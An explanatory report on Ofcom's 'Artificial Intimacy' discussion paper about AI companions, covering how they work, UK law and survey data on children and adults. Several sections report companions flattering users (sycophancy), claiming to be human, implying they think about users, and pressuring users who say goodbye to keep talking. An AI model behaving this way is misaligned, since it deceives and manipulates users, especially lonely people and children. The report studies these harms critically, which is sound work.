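# Ofcom's "Artificial Intimacy" discussion paper on AI companions

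## AI companions, Ofcom and the Online Safety Act

An AI companion is a chatbot that people use for friendship, romance, emotional support or company. It generates its replies with a language model, which is software that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue the text it receives. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on AI companions, on 24 November 2026. The main relevant law is the Online Safety Act 2023, which gives certain online services duties to protect their users. Whether the Act covers a particular companion depends on what the product does, whatever its maker calls it, so how companions work matters both legally and for assessing harm.

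Some companies build chatbots, such as Replika, specifically for companionship. Each Replika user creates a single, highly customisable companion after a long sign-up survey about their desires and mental health, according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps. Character.AI instead offers a great many AI characters, which are chatbots that each play a named persona, invented or modelled on a real person. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025), a scan of 110 platforms, found that half of Character.AI's ten most-used characters in April 2025 came from anime and video games.

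ChatGPT, by contrast, is sold as a general-purpose chatbot, though some people also use it for company. The Autonomy Institute (2025), a British research organisation, describes how people first used such tools to draft emails and summarise reports, and over time began turning to them for emotional support. One person's use can change in the same way. Stanford Medicine (2025) recounts a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide. They say he first asked ChatGPT for help with homework and later came to treat it as a confidant.

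Researchers disagree about how much this difference between products matters. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report written with six colleagues at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the AI company Anthropic, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category" and says the same attachments and risks can arise with any sufficiently capable chatbot. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM, 2025) puts more weight on intent, arguing that companies design companions "for attachment, not just engagement". Both can be right, since Linthicum describes what happens to users and AIBM describes what companies set out to do, but they lead to different definitions. A rule written for products like Replika would not cover a teenager who confides in ChatGPT. A rule written for a mode of use would have to specify which conversations count, which is hard to do. Qian and colleagues put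 the share of general-purpose chatbot use that involves building a relationship at anywhere from 3.4% to 39.8%, and the upper figure includes casual small talk.

### How a companion produces the sense of a relationship

In an invented example, Tom has set up a companion named Wren. On Monday night he types that he has a job interview on Thursday and is dreading it. He gets back a question about what worries him most, along with the line "I'm always on your side." On Thursday evening his phone buzzes with an unprompted message: "How did it go? I've been thinking about you all day." Tom writes that it went badly and that the interviewer was rude, and gets the reply that they didn't deserve him. Below that reply is a button for continuing the conversation by voice, a feature for subscribers.

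A language model generates all of Wren's words, a fragment at a time. In the usual design, the model keeps nothing between replies. Each time Tom sends a message, the app assembles a block of text containing instructions about who Wren is, some stored notes about Tom, the recent conversation and his new message, and the model continues it. Anything that makes Wren seem like the same character from day to day has to be in that block. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) describes such a system. The researchers built a companion called Lita and gave it to a small group of users for about a month. Lita ran on an openly available model with no extra training for the role, so the character came from the software and text around the model.

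The instructions set the persona. Wren's might read, "You are Wren, 29, warm and a bit teasing. You care about Tom and you take his side." Lita's instructions specified a child near the end of primary school who spoke casually, in one or two sentences, and never poetically. Sometimes the platform writes the persona and sometimes the user does. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of romantic relationships with chatbots, describes both. Ready-made characters tend to be stable and may come with professional voice acting. People who make their own fill in a form specifying what the character should call them, its purpose, a description, a reference image and a voice.

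Memory allowed Wren to bring up the interview. An app could in principle give the model every past conversation in full, but many store a selection. Lita's software kept the last 20 turns of conversation and up to 100 facts about each user, each with a confidence score that fell when the user contradicted the fact. *ZifaMem* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate system from a company that makes companion software. The system sorts past dialogue into session summaries, records of particular episodes and a general model of the user. Replies scored 11.4% higher for emotional intelligence with this system than with the whole raw history (95% confidence interval 6.3% to 17.1%). A language model did the scoring, and the company has an interest in the result, so the number is weak evidence about how real users would feel. Still, two other memory systems in the same test also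 beat the raw history, which suggests that selecting and organising memories improves the replies.

Companions can also bring up accurate memories at the wrong moment. In interviews for *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), one user recalled a role-play in which the companion dropped a life-or-death scene to soothe a fear of thunder that the user had once mentioned. That paper proposes putting each memory through five checks in order and using it in a reply only if it passes all of them. *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a study of Chinese women who use an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul, found that when the companion forgot things, the women experienced it as a romantic partner forgetting who they were rather than as an ordinary bug.

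Voice and images add to the effect. Speech software reads the model's text aloud in a chosen voice, and an image generator can produce pictures of the character. Nomi, another companion app, has voice calls, generated images and video, and group chats with several characters, according to *Playing Games with My Heart*. Qian and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which indicate that voice can more than double the frequency of casual conversation with a chatbot.

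Companion apps can also send messages unprompted. In Lita's case, a program ran every three minutes for each user. It picked one of three prompts (the recent conversation, a stored memory, or a "self-thought"), had the model draft a message, and passed the draft to a second model call with instructions to hold it back when in doubt. Messages had to be at least five minutes apart. Wren's Thursday message could come from just a stored date and a timer. Nothing in such an app spends the day thinking about Tom, despite the wording of the message. *A Generative AI-Driven Architecture for Whole-Home Intelligent Services* (2026), an engineering paper on AI in the home, treats unprompted contact as what separates companionship from merely answering, but also as the feature most likely to overstep. It warns that care turns into disturbance unless users can control how often the messages come, what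 they are about and when they stop for the night. One interviewee in *Before Bringing It Up* had switched these messages off.

Finally, Wren's voice costs extra, and charging for features in this way is common. On many platforms, especially the sexual ones, Qian and colleagues found subscriptions that unlock explicit content and unlimited messages. Others sell in-app currencies, or pay the people who create popular characters according to measures such as the number of messages. *Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots* proposes the term "intimacy capitalism" for the way firms shape these relationships and earn money from them. The worry is that a company whose revenue depends on more messages or more intimate features has a reason to encourage them, whether or not they are good for Tom.

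Users' accumulated relationships with their AI companions are worth something to a buyer. Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). On 2 December it announced a winning bid of more than $32 million for the platform, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The sale includes user information, so that people keep their characters and chat histories, but excludes accounts belonging to under-18s. The company denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. The sale still needs court approval, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

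### Four terms for the risks

Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities, such as feelings, to something that is not human. People readily do this with pets, cars and chatbots, but a companion's design can encourage it. *CompanionSim* (2026), a project that generates artificial conversations for testing chatbots, sorts the behaviours that make a chatbot seem human into two groups: claims about the relationship, such as a romantic bond, and claims to have emotions, a body or desires. A message such as "I've been thinking about you all day" has elements of both. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of long-term companion users, describes how design features create an illusion of social presence, which leads users to credit the companion with social qualities, which in turn can lead to attachment.

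Some companions even claim to be people. In early November 2026 the legal scholar Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked several whether they were human. A time-travelling character on Character.AI replied "Yes, I am", and one on the app Kindroid claimed to bleed and feel pain. Two characters on a third app, Nastia, gave opposite answers. Pi, a chatbot that doesn't play a fictional character, replied that it was an AI. These few conversations cannot show how common such claims are, but the claims fit the mechanism above, in which a model continues a text that casts it as a person.

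Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. When Tom reads that the interviewers didn't deserve him, the reply is based only on his own account. A friend might have asked whether he turned up late. Sycophancy arises partly because developers tune language models on people's ratings of replies, and people tend to like agreement. A persona instructed to take Tom's side adds to this tendency. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) lists sycophancy among the design features associated with emotional risk, alongside features that make a chatbot seem human, prolong conversations or make it hard to leave. It also cautions that there is little evidence so far that such features cause harm across a whole population, although a growing body of research finds a correlation between chatbot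 use and harm.

Emotional dependence is reliance on a companion for comfort to a degree that harms the user or is hard to stop. Being fond of a companion or chatting with it every night does not meet that definition. If Tom began turning down friends to stay in with Wren, or tried to give the app up and could not, that would come closer. AIBM points to documented symptoms resembling withdrawal among users whose companion service shut down, and thinks the risk is concentrated in heavy users, who are often isolated already. It also notes early studies in which some users reported less loneliness and better mood. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) offers the hypothesis, for others to test, that stopping may be hard partly because these relationships have no natural endpoint. Friends move away, marry or quarrel, while a companion stays available for as long as the company runs it.

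Cumulative harm builds up over many conversations, even though no single message is illegal or plainly harmful. Suppose that over six months Tom receives several hundred messages like the one about the interviewers, and gradually stops applying for jobs. A moderator who read any one of them would find nothing to remove. Cumulative harm is therefore hard to address with any system that judges pieces of content individually, and researchers would have to follow people for months to detect it.

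### The regulator and the law

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, oversees phones and broadband, television and radio, the post, the radio spectrum and, most recently, online safety. Its chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, called it a "multiregulator" in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the transcript of a parliamentary hearing on 20 October. He told MPs that the old Ofcom dealt with telecoms competition and broadcasting standards, and that it had since added 450 people for online safety. Ofcom implements and enforces rules that Parliament makes. It cannot extend its own powers, but it can study matters outside them. In June, Ofcom (2026) committed in its plans for AI work to examine what companions mean for online safety, citing concerns that they encourage unhealthy relationships and "create harmful dependencies".

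The Online Safety Act requires the companies that run certain online services to assess and reduce the risk of harm to their users, especially children. Ofcom writes codes that explain how to comply, and can investigate and fine companies that fail to. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) lists three kinds of service that the rules cover. User-to-user services, such as social media, let people encounter content that other users have made or shared. Search services search more than one website or database. The third kind is services that publish pornography, which must use highly effective age assurance, the Act's standard for age checks strong enough to keep children out. The Act has no separate category for AI companions, so the rules cover a companion only if it is one of these services or part of one, which leaves some companions outside the rules.

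## What the discussion paper says

On 24 November 2026 Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy* with supporting research on how people in the UK use AI companions. Its news release that morning, *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), mentions companionship, but the headline figure covers children who use chatbots for any purpose. Telecompaper's trade-press report, *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK*, also led with that figure. The figure is a poor guide to how common AI companions are, because only 9% of the children who used chatbots told Ofcom they did so for company or someone to talk to.

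Ofcom uses discussion papers to explore how people's use of AI is changing and what new safety risks may follow. They are not rules or formal guidance, and no company has to change its product because of one. Ofcom's website lists *Artificial Intimacy* as research, separately from proposals under consultation and decisions. The paper may still influence the law, since Ofcom is supporting the government as it considers whether to change the regulator's powers.

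*The Era of Answer Engines*, an earlier Ofcom paper in the series, came out in November 2025 and covered AI search, meaning chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI summaries on Google's results pages. It explained how the technology works, which companies lead the market, how people use it, and what problems it creates for consumers and affected industries. ChatGPT is relevant to both papers because the same person may use it to look something up and later to talk about a bad day. But the Act has a category for search and none for companionship, so the earlier paper was closer to Ofcom's existing duties.

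### The risks Ofcom raises

Children of the Digital Age, an Irish organisation that teaches online safety to schools and families, discussed the paper in five articles over the next two days. The articles combine Ofcom's points with other research. According to the articles, Ofcom is concerned about sycophancy, or excessive agreement, the subject of *What Happens When AI Always Tells Children They Are Right?* (2026), and about pressure to keep talking. According to *How AI Companions Can Emotionally Manipulate Children* (2026), Ofcom highlights a Harvard Business School working paper on companions that try to stop users who say goodbye from leaving.

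In Ofcom's research, half of the British adults who had interacted with an AI character said they felt emotionally connected to it, and 69% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 felt supported by the chatbot they used, as *Do Children Really Understand That AI Cannot Feel?* (2026) reports. Feeling supported is a modest benefit in itself, but as the article points out, it doesn't show that the chatbot gives good emotional care or that the child is better off months later. A lonely child whom the chatbot helped through a hard week could give the same answer as one who has stopped looking for friends.

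Some of these risks are probably connected. Children of the Digital Age describes an April 2026 study in *Nature* in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained five AI models to reply more warmly and compared them with the originals. The warmer versions were about 40% more likely to agree with users' incorrect beliefs, and their error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher across the tasks. A company that makes its companion more affectionate may therefore also make it more sycophantic without intending to.

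"Artificial Intimacy" identifies sycophancy as a concern for Ofcom, but companies still have no guidance to follow on it. The Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, wrote in a discussion of answer engines that no regulator had issued specific guidance on sycophancy as a separate risk. The ODI thinks sycophancy is hard to fix because the training that causes it is hard to separate from the training that makes a model useful.

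### Harm that develops over a conversation

Ofcom also considers risks beyond individual harmful messages. A chatbot can seem attentive, adapt to earlier conversations and offer reassurance, and harm may come from how the exchange develops over time. This is close to the idea of cumulative harm, which *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) illustrates with a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle disagreements with friends.

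To extend that example, suppose Maya, who is 12, finishes her maths homework with a chatbot and then tells it that her friend Ellie has stopped talking to her. The chatbot replies sympathetically that she did nothing wrong, which may well be true. Two days later she describes a row in a group chat and asks who was right. The chatbot has only her account, and its answer favours her. By the end of term she has asked it about a dozen quarrels and been told she was right every time, and she no longer tries to sort them out with Ellie.

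A filter that checked each reply for sexual content, threats or encouragement of self-harm would pass all of them. A safety tester who typed in Maya's first question would find nothing wrong either. The problem appears only across the series, because Maya keeps making the same kind of request, gets the same verdict each time, and never gets a reply that suggests talking to Ellie.

A tester could look for this by running the whole series of quarrels and checking whether the companion ever pushes back. Detecting it in real use is harder. The company would have to track a child's conversations for weeks, with some loss of privacy for the child. Simply counting requests would be misleading, because a girl who wanted help wording a dozen apologies would come back just as often as Maya and would probably benefit.

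Other researchers have found some evidence for the separate steps in this story. In a paper published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people who had talked to an overly agreeable AI became more convinced that they were right in a disagreement and less willing to take steps to resolve it. They also tended to trust and prefer that AI, which would give someone like Maya a reason to go back to it.

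Children of the Digital Age reports that a later study of repeated use included a three-week experiment in which participants who used an agreeable AI became less satisfied with their interactions with other people. By the end, they were almost as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family.

The length of a single conversation seems to matter too. For *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism, ran 180 test conversations with ten AI systems, each up to ten prompts long and involving antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. According to Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026), the researchers rated about one in thirty replies from mainstream systems as high-risk. Potentially harmful replies became more likely as the conversations went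 on, so testing only the first prompt would have understated the risk. These replies more often reinforced conspiracy theories than encouraged violence. Among the mainstream systems, dedicated companions did worse than general-purpose assistants.

None of these studies shows what happens to children over years of use, since ten prompts amount to a single sitting and three weeks is also short. They give good reason to test chatbots over long conversations, as Ofcom's point implies, but they cannot establish how many children end up like Maya.

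### Responses to the paper

Children of the Digital Age largely accepts Ofcom's concern about how conversations develop. It therefore calls for safety tests that cover extended conversations and check whether a chatbot recognises repeated requests for reassurance and encourages the child to seek help from people. It argues that blocking certain words or topics cannot establish that an ongoing conversation is suitable for a child.

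Children of the Digital Age also advises schools to find out whether role-play and similar features can be restricted before they recommend a chatbot. A teacher who recommends one for practising vocabulary has not approved everything else it does, but parents and pupils may reasonably assume that it is safe in general. If the same account allows unrestricted role-play at home, the school has in effect introduced the child to a companion.

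"Artificial Intimacy" warns against treating Ofcom's finding that 9% of child users want company as a measure of harm, since a child can enjoy a fictional conversation without becoming attached. The figure could also miss a child like Maya, who might say she uses the chatbot for homework and advice.

On 8 December, two weeks after the paper came out, the government opened a seven-week consultation on closing a gap in online safety law so that more chatbots must protect people from illegal content (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026). A duty limited to illegal content would not help Maya, because nothing in the replies she received was illegal.

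## The survey of children aged 8 to 17

In August and September 2026 Ofcom surveyed 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17, along with their parents. Among the children who use the internet, 81% had used an AI chatbot in the previous six months. Most of the other results are percentages of those chatbot users, not of all children, so a headline that leaves this out can overstate them.

The table converts the main results into shares of all online children in the survey. Most of the figures come from Children of the Digital Age, but those for weekly use and for questions and interests come from a Bangla-language report by the news site bdnews24.com (2026). The conversion assumes that nearly every child surveyed was online and that the 81% applies to the whole age range, which is not certain.

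| Result | Share of chatbot users | Share of online children | Approximate respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot in the past six months | 100% | 81% | 1,623 |
| Use one at least weekly | 82% | 66% | 1,331 |
| Felt supported by it | 69% | 56% | 1,120 |
| Used it for questions and interests | 54% | 44% | 877 |
| Used it for schoolwork or homework | 53% | 43% | 860 |
| Use one daily | 35% | 28% | 568 |
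| Used it for company or someone to talk to | 9% | 7% | 146 |

Children could give more than one reason, so a boy who asks a chatbot about football, gets help with fractions and tells it about his day would be counted in three rows. The 9% who use a chatbot for company are therefore not a separate group of "companion users", and company may be a small part of what they use it for. The results also don't show how many of them use one every day, because the 35% covers daily use for any purpose.

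Although 69% of users felt supported, only 9% gave company as a reason for use, so at least 60% felt supported without giving that reason. Many of them probably had practical help in mind, such as help with difficult homework. The 69% is therefore not a count of children who get emotional support from a machine.

Roleplay is harder to interpret. Among recent chatbot users aged 13 to 17, 35% had tried it at some point, and according to bdnews24.com this included asking the chatbot to behave like a person and make decisions. That could mean practising French with a pretend waiter, playing a text adventure, or talking every night to an invented boyfriend. Only the last is clearly companion use. The 35% also cannot be compared directly with the 9%, because the roleplay question covered only teenagers and asked about any time in the past.

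### Which ages the 81% covers

News reports disagree about which age group the headline figure of 81% covers. Children of the Digital Age and bdnews24.com both apply it to children aged 8 to 17. Telecompaper applies it to those aged 11 to 17, although it uses the wider range for the 9% figure. The headline of Ofcom's news release doesn't resolve the disagreement, because it refers to "UK children" without giving an age range.

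The wider range seems more likely, since it matches the ages Ofcom surveyed and two of the three reports give it. Younger children tend to use chatbots less, though, which leaves some doubt. Children of the Digital Age cites Irish research from September 2026 by the charity CyberSafeKids, in which 55% of primary pupils aged 8 to 12 used chatbots, compared with 76% of secondary pupils aged 12 to 15. A UK figure of 81% for all ages from 8 up would be higher than either. This is only weak evidence, because the research covered a different country and may have asked different questions.

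Whether the 81% covers all ages from 8 to 17 or only 11 to 17 makes little difference to the estimate of how many children use chatbots for company. Suppose it covers only ages 11 to 17, the sample has equal numbers at each age, and 55% of those aged 8 to 10 use chatbots. Then about 73% of the whole sample are users, and the 9% of users who turn to chatbots for company make up 6.6% of online children instead of 7.3%. Even if no child under 11 had used a chatbot, the share would be 5.1%. The true share is probably between one child in twenty and one in thirteen, whichever report is right.

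### Children compared with adults

Ofcom's comparison figure for adults is 64%, from a survey of 2,081 people in Great Britain, which excludes Northern Ireland. The gap of 17 percentage points is much too large to be due to sampling error, which would be about 3 points on the difference for samples of this size.

Most of the gap between children and adults probably comes from older people who don't use AI. In Ofcom's earlier study of adults, *Passive social media use, AI companionship and online side hustles*, 54% used AI tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, but the figure was 79% among those aged 16 to 24 and 74% among those aged 25 to 34. A 15-year-old's habits may therefore not differ much from a 22-year-old's. If so, safety rules that change at the age of 18 would divide two groups with similar chatbot use.

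Children's use of AI has probably grown, but the new survey is weak evidence of how fast. In May, Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026) put AI use at 56% of children aged 8 to 17, and at 66% of those aged 16 and 17. The new figure is 81%, but it covers chatbot use over a six-month period, while the earlier figure covers AI in general. Ofcom also noted in May that many children did not seem to distinguish between different AI tools. A child who reads the AI summary at the top of a search page might call that using a chatbot, or might not think of it as AI at all. Small changes in how an interviewer explains the question could therefore move the result by several points.

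### How many children want company

The 9% figure corresponds to about 146 of the 1,623 children in the survey who used chatbots. For a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of sampling error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of people. Here, that is about 1.4 percentage points, so the range is 7.6% to 10.4% of users. The matching figure for all online children is 7.3%, give or take 1.1 points.

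Survey companies also weight responses, counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample matches the population. This usually widens the margin of error somewhat, but the estimate is still a fairly precise measure of how children answered this question. The UK has roughly eight million children aged 8 to 17, so 7% would be more than half a million.

The wording of the question matters more than the sampling error. Ofcom reported in its May research that 11% of children aged 8 to 17 had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend". In the new survey the figure was 7% of all children, even though more children were using AI by then. As a share of AI users, the May figure is about 20%, more than double the equivalent figure in the new survey. The difference probably arose because some children who had once talked to an AI as if to a friend did not think of company as a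 reason they used it. It is hard to believe that children lost interest in talking to chatbots over the same months in which they took them up in large numbers.

The online-safety organisation Internet Matters had already asked children about something closer to attachment for its *Me Myself AI Report* (2025). In that survey, 35% of children who had used AI chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of vulnerable children. Almost a quarter had sought advice from a chatbot, and 12% said they talked to chatbots because they had no one else to speak with.

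These answers are compatible with Ofcom's, because a child can find that a chatbot feels like a friend while using it mainly for homework. People can therefore quote 9% or 35%, depending on whether they want a small or large number, and both figures come from real surveys. The 12% may be the most worrying figure, because it is about a lack of other people in the child's life rather than how pleasant the chatbot is to talk to. However, a child who gives that answer may mean either that nobody was available at the time or that they have nobody at all.

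### Attachment, harm and cause

Children's reasons for opening an app don't measure how attached they are to it. To estimate emotional dependence, a researcher would need to ask, for example, whether the children had tried and failed to stop using the app, or how they would feel if it shut down. Ofcom's finding on adults' emotional connection to AI characters gives no estimate for children, because it covers a different age group and a different kind of use.

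Even with better questions, 146 children is a small sample. If half of them said they often felt lonely, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points either way. For boys and girls separately, it would be more than 11 points. Ofcom would need a larger sample of these children to compare 9-year-olds with 16-year-olds, or those who use a general-purpose chatbot with those who use a dedicated companion app.

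The survey also relies on what children report, and children may not notice that something is harming them. Maya, the invented 12-year-old who stopped making up with her friends, would probably have said she felt supported. Other children may play down a habit that embarrasses them, particularly if a parent is nearby when they answer.

Establishing cause is harder still. If the 146 turned out to be lonelier than other children, the chatbots might have displaced their friends. Or the children might have been lonely first and gone looking for something to talk to, in which case the chatbots might even be helping. They might also have lost their friends and had more free time for some other reason, such as moving to a new school. A single survey would produce the same results in all three cases. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by surveying the same children again several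 months later to see which change came first, and randomised trials can separate them more reliably.

### The teenagers who say that AI understands

Andrew McStay and Vian Bakir, of Bangor University, asked teenagers in more detail how they see AI companions. The research company Walnut Unlimited surveyed 1,009 users aged 13 to 18 for them from 7 to 17 November 2025, according to *UK national survey on teen AI companion user attitudes* (2026). That was about nine months before Ofcom's fieldwork.

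*Intimate Functionality* (McStay, 2026) concludes that about 79% of the UK teenagers in its sample had used an AI companion. The researchers screened 1,279 teenagers to find users, and only 270 were non-users. At first sight, the 79% figure conflicts sharply with Ofcom's finding that about 7% of online children use a chatbot for company.

The difference comes mostly from how the surveys define a companion. Of the 31 applications listed in the Bangor survey, teenagers overwhelmingly reported using ChatGPT, at 78%. Their most common reason was getting advice, followed by entertainment and curiosity, with romance and sex last at around 5%. The 79% is very close to Ofcom's 81% for using any chatbot, and a third of the Bangor sample used a companion on most days, which is similar to Ofcom's 35% for daily use. McStay and Bakir seem to have reached much the same broad population as Ofcom and described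 it with a different word. Few people would call ChatGPT a companion because a teenager asked it for advice on which A-levels to take.

McStay, by contrast, concludes that teenagers use mainstream chatbots as confidants and that a policy aimed only at companion products would miss most of this. He has good evidence for part of this. Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions* (2026) reports that 52% of the 1,009 users had confided in an AI about something important or serious at least once. That is about 41% of all the teenagers screened. Ofcom's question about company would miss many of them, since a teenager who asks for advice about a parent's illness may not be looking for company. However, "at least once" is a low threshold, which counts a teenager who sent a single message about exam nerves the same as one who confided every night for a year.

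Of the same users, 44% found conversations with AI less satisfying than those with real-life friends, 32% found them more satisfying, and 24% saw little difference. For a serious matter, 44% would never choose an AI over a real person. Most (67%) thought AI had no effect on their friendships, 26% thought it was helping them make more friends, and 7%, or about 70 teenagers, thought it was replacing some of their friendships.

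Bangor University reports the researchers' view that, for most users, these systems do not appear to replace friendships or cause widespread harm. Bakir cautions against "defaulting to moral panic", while supporting efforts to prevent extreme cases. That is a reasonable reading of what teenagers believe about their own lives, but it is weaker evidence about what is happening to them, for the reasons that apply to Ofcom's survey. This caution applies to both negative and positive answers. McStay later describes the 7% as "withdrawing into these relationships", which is more than they said, and the 26% may also be wrong about their new friends.

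Among users, 56% believed that AI systems used for companionship can think or understand, and 77% rejected the idea that they can feel. Since the two figures add up to 133%, at least 33% of users must believe that these systems can think or understand but cannot feel.

McStay and Bakir's report is titled *Do AI Companions Understand? Most UK Teens Say Yes*, as listed in the Emotional AI Lab's *Companions*. The title slightly overstates the result, because the 56% is a share of users. That is about 565 teenagers, or 44% of the 1,279 whom the researchers screened. For most of those screened to agree, at least 75 of the 270 non-users would have had to agree too, but the survey covered only users. "Think or understand" also combines two ideas. Someone might agree because ChatGPT usually understands what they are asking, without believing that it thinks.

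The question about feelings has a similar problem. McStay infers that nearly a quarter of users believe AI can feel, because 77% said it cannot. If the survey offered a "don't know" option, some of the remaining 23% may have been unsure, and the number who firmly believe that a chatbot has feelings could be much smaller. But these may be the teenagers to whom a message such as "I've been thinking about you all day" matters most.

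### How children judge a chatbot's mind

Studies of younger children have found a similar split between thinking and feeling. Children of the Digital Age describes a 2025 experiment in which Ying Xu and colleagues had 119 children aged 4 to 8 each do a storytelling activity with an AI chatbot, an adult in the room, or an adult heard through a speaker. Children generally thought the chatbot had some ability to think and act, but credited it with fewer feelings and sensations than the adult in the room.

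Antonia Rosada and Nicole Krämer found something similar among German primary school pupils in their study *Using Without Understanding*. They describe the pattern as selective anthropomorphism, in which a child attributes some human qualities to a chatbot but not others. A child might believe, for instance, that it can follow instructions but cannot feel pain. The pupils could use a chatbot well even though their explanations of AI had large gaps.

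The pupils' answers about trust are perhaps more important for companions. Most believed that the chatbot genuinely wanted to help them, and many trusted it to solve problems and give truthful answers. They were less sure that it could keep a secret, and the planned sale of Character.AI's chat histories suggests that this doubt is sensible. Their belief that it wants to help is harder to justify, because a friendly tone doesn't show whose interests the product serves.

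British teenagers also show a fair amount of trust in AI. In the Bangor survey, 53% had moderate to complete trust in the information and advice they got from AI companions, 34% were neutral and 13% distrusted it. When Ofcom asked AI users aged 13 to 17 about news in its May research, four in ten said they would trust an AI-generated article at least as much as one written by a human, and 43% said they would trust it less. Just over half of teenagers were confident that they could recognise AI-generated content, but a quarter of those failed to identify the AI-generated image in Ofcom's test.

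These studies suggest that the common worry about children mistaking a chatbot for a person is slightly misplaced. Most of the teenagers in the Bangor survey already reject the idea that AI can feel, so they would learn nothing new from a reminder that it can't. They may still take a chatbot's advice because they think it understands them, and a younger child may take it because the chatbot seems to want to help. A child can believe either of these things without thinking the chatbot is human.

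Children may find it harder to distinguish a chatbot from a person when they can only hear a voice. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, the contrast between the chatbot and the human became less clear when the human was only a voice from a speaker. The experiment split 119 children into three groups, probably of around 40 each. All the children were 8 or younger, and Ofcom's survey starts at 8, so the result may not apply to teenagers. But some companion apps already offer voice calls, where a child can't see a face or body that would help tell the two apart.

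## How adults in the UK use AI companions

Ofcom found that half of British adults who had interacted with an AI character felt emotionally connected to it. This finding doesn't show what share of all adults had tried one. The best guide to that share is a survey by Oxford researchers Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*. In it, 20.2% of respondents had used an AI companion at least once, for example on a character-based platform such as Replika or Character.AI.

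Half of that would be 10% of adults, which is probably too high, because the people in the Oxford sample used AI much more than the general public. Almost 93% of them had tried a chatbot, compared with 64% of adults in Ofcom's survey. If Ofcom's chatbot users had tried companions at the same rate as Oxford's, about 14% of adults would have used one, and about 7%, or nearly four million people, would have felt connected to one.

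The figure of one half is also imprecise. If Ofcom put the question to the same 2,081 adults it asked about chatbots, and 14% of them had used a character, then about 290 people answered, and the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points either way.

The figure shows that many people get more from AI characters than passing amusement, but it does not measure emotional dependence. People also feel emotionally connected to characters in novels. A woman who was upset when a character died in her fantasy role-play could truthfully say she felt connected, and so could a man who can't sleep until his companion has said goodnight.

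The number was lower in an American survey, where 36% of AI companion users felt emotionally connected and 31% considered an AI a friend, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*. The difference may come from who counted as a user. The American questions included uses such as chatting to an AI while driving or preparing a meal, and people who do that are probably less attached than people who have chosen a character to talk to.

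### The Oxford survey

Enock and Margetts surveyed 2,002 UK adults online in December 2025. According to the study's press release, the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026), the AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, partly funded the study, but the funders had no role in its design or analysis.

Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. The sample matched the UK population on age, gender and region, but not on everything relevant, since 59% had a university degree and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good. About 68% of the sample used chatbots at least weekly, compared with 35% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. A 2025/26 survey by DSIT, the government's science and technology department,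 found that in the previous three months, 56% of adults had used AI that generates human-like text or speech. Enock and Margetts warn that their overall rates of use probably don't hold for the whole country.

Most people who had tried a companion were not heavy users. Of the roughly 400 respondents who had tried one, 31% had used one only once or twice, while 44% used one at least weekly and 7.6% used one every day. Emotional dependence is most plausible among the daily users, but there were only about 30 of them (1.5% of the whole sample), far too few to analyse separately.

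Of the weekly chatbot users in the survey, 91% said they used chatbots for practical tasks at least occasionally. Far fewer said they did so for personal and emotional support (31%), deep and meaningful conversation (25%), or role-play and character-based interactions (14%).

These categories are wider than their names suggest. "Personal and emotional support" included asking for help with important decisions, so it could cover asking whether to remortgage a house. "Deep and meaningful conversations" included discussing music or politics. The survey also cannot support the press release's claim that people are "increasingly" turning to AI for support, because it included these questions only once.

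Men had about 32% lower odds than women of using a chatbot for personal support, but 51% higher odds of using one for role-play. A study that recruited only from companion apps might find mostly men and miss many of the women who discuss their problems with a general-purpose chatbot. Younger adults were more likely to use chatbots for each purpose. Having a degree made no significant difference to either, although it did for practical tasks.

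About 75% of weekly users did not change the chatbot's tone settings, so for most of them the company decides how warm or flattering the chatbot is. Only 12% said that talking to one did not feel human-like at all, and 5% said it felt completely human-like. Those 5% may still have known that they were not talking to a person.

On personal relationships, 38% of respondents at least somewhat trusted chatbots to be accurate. Respondents trusted friends, experts and online search more. Enock and Margetts suggest that people may choose a source they trust enough over a better one that is harder to reach.

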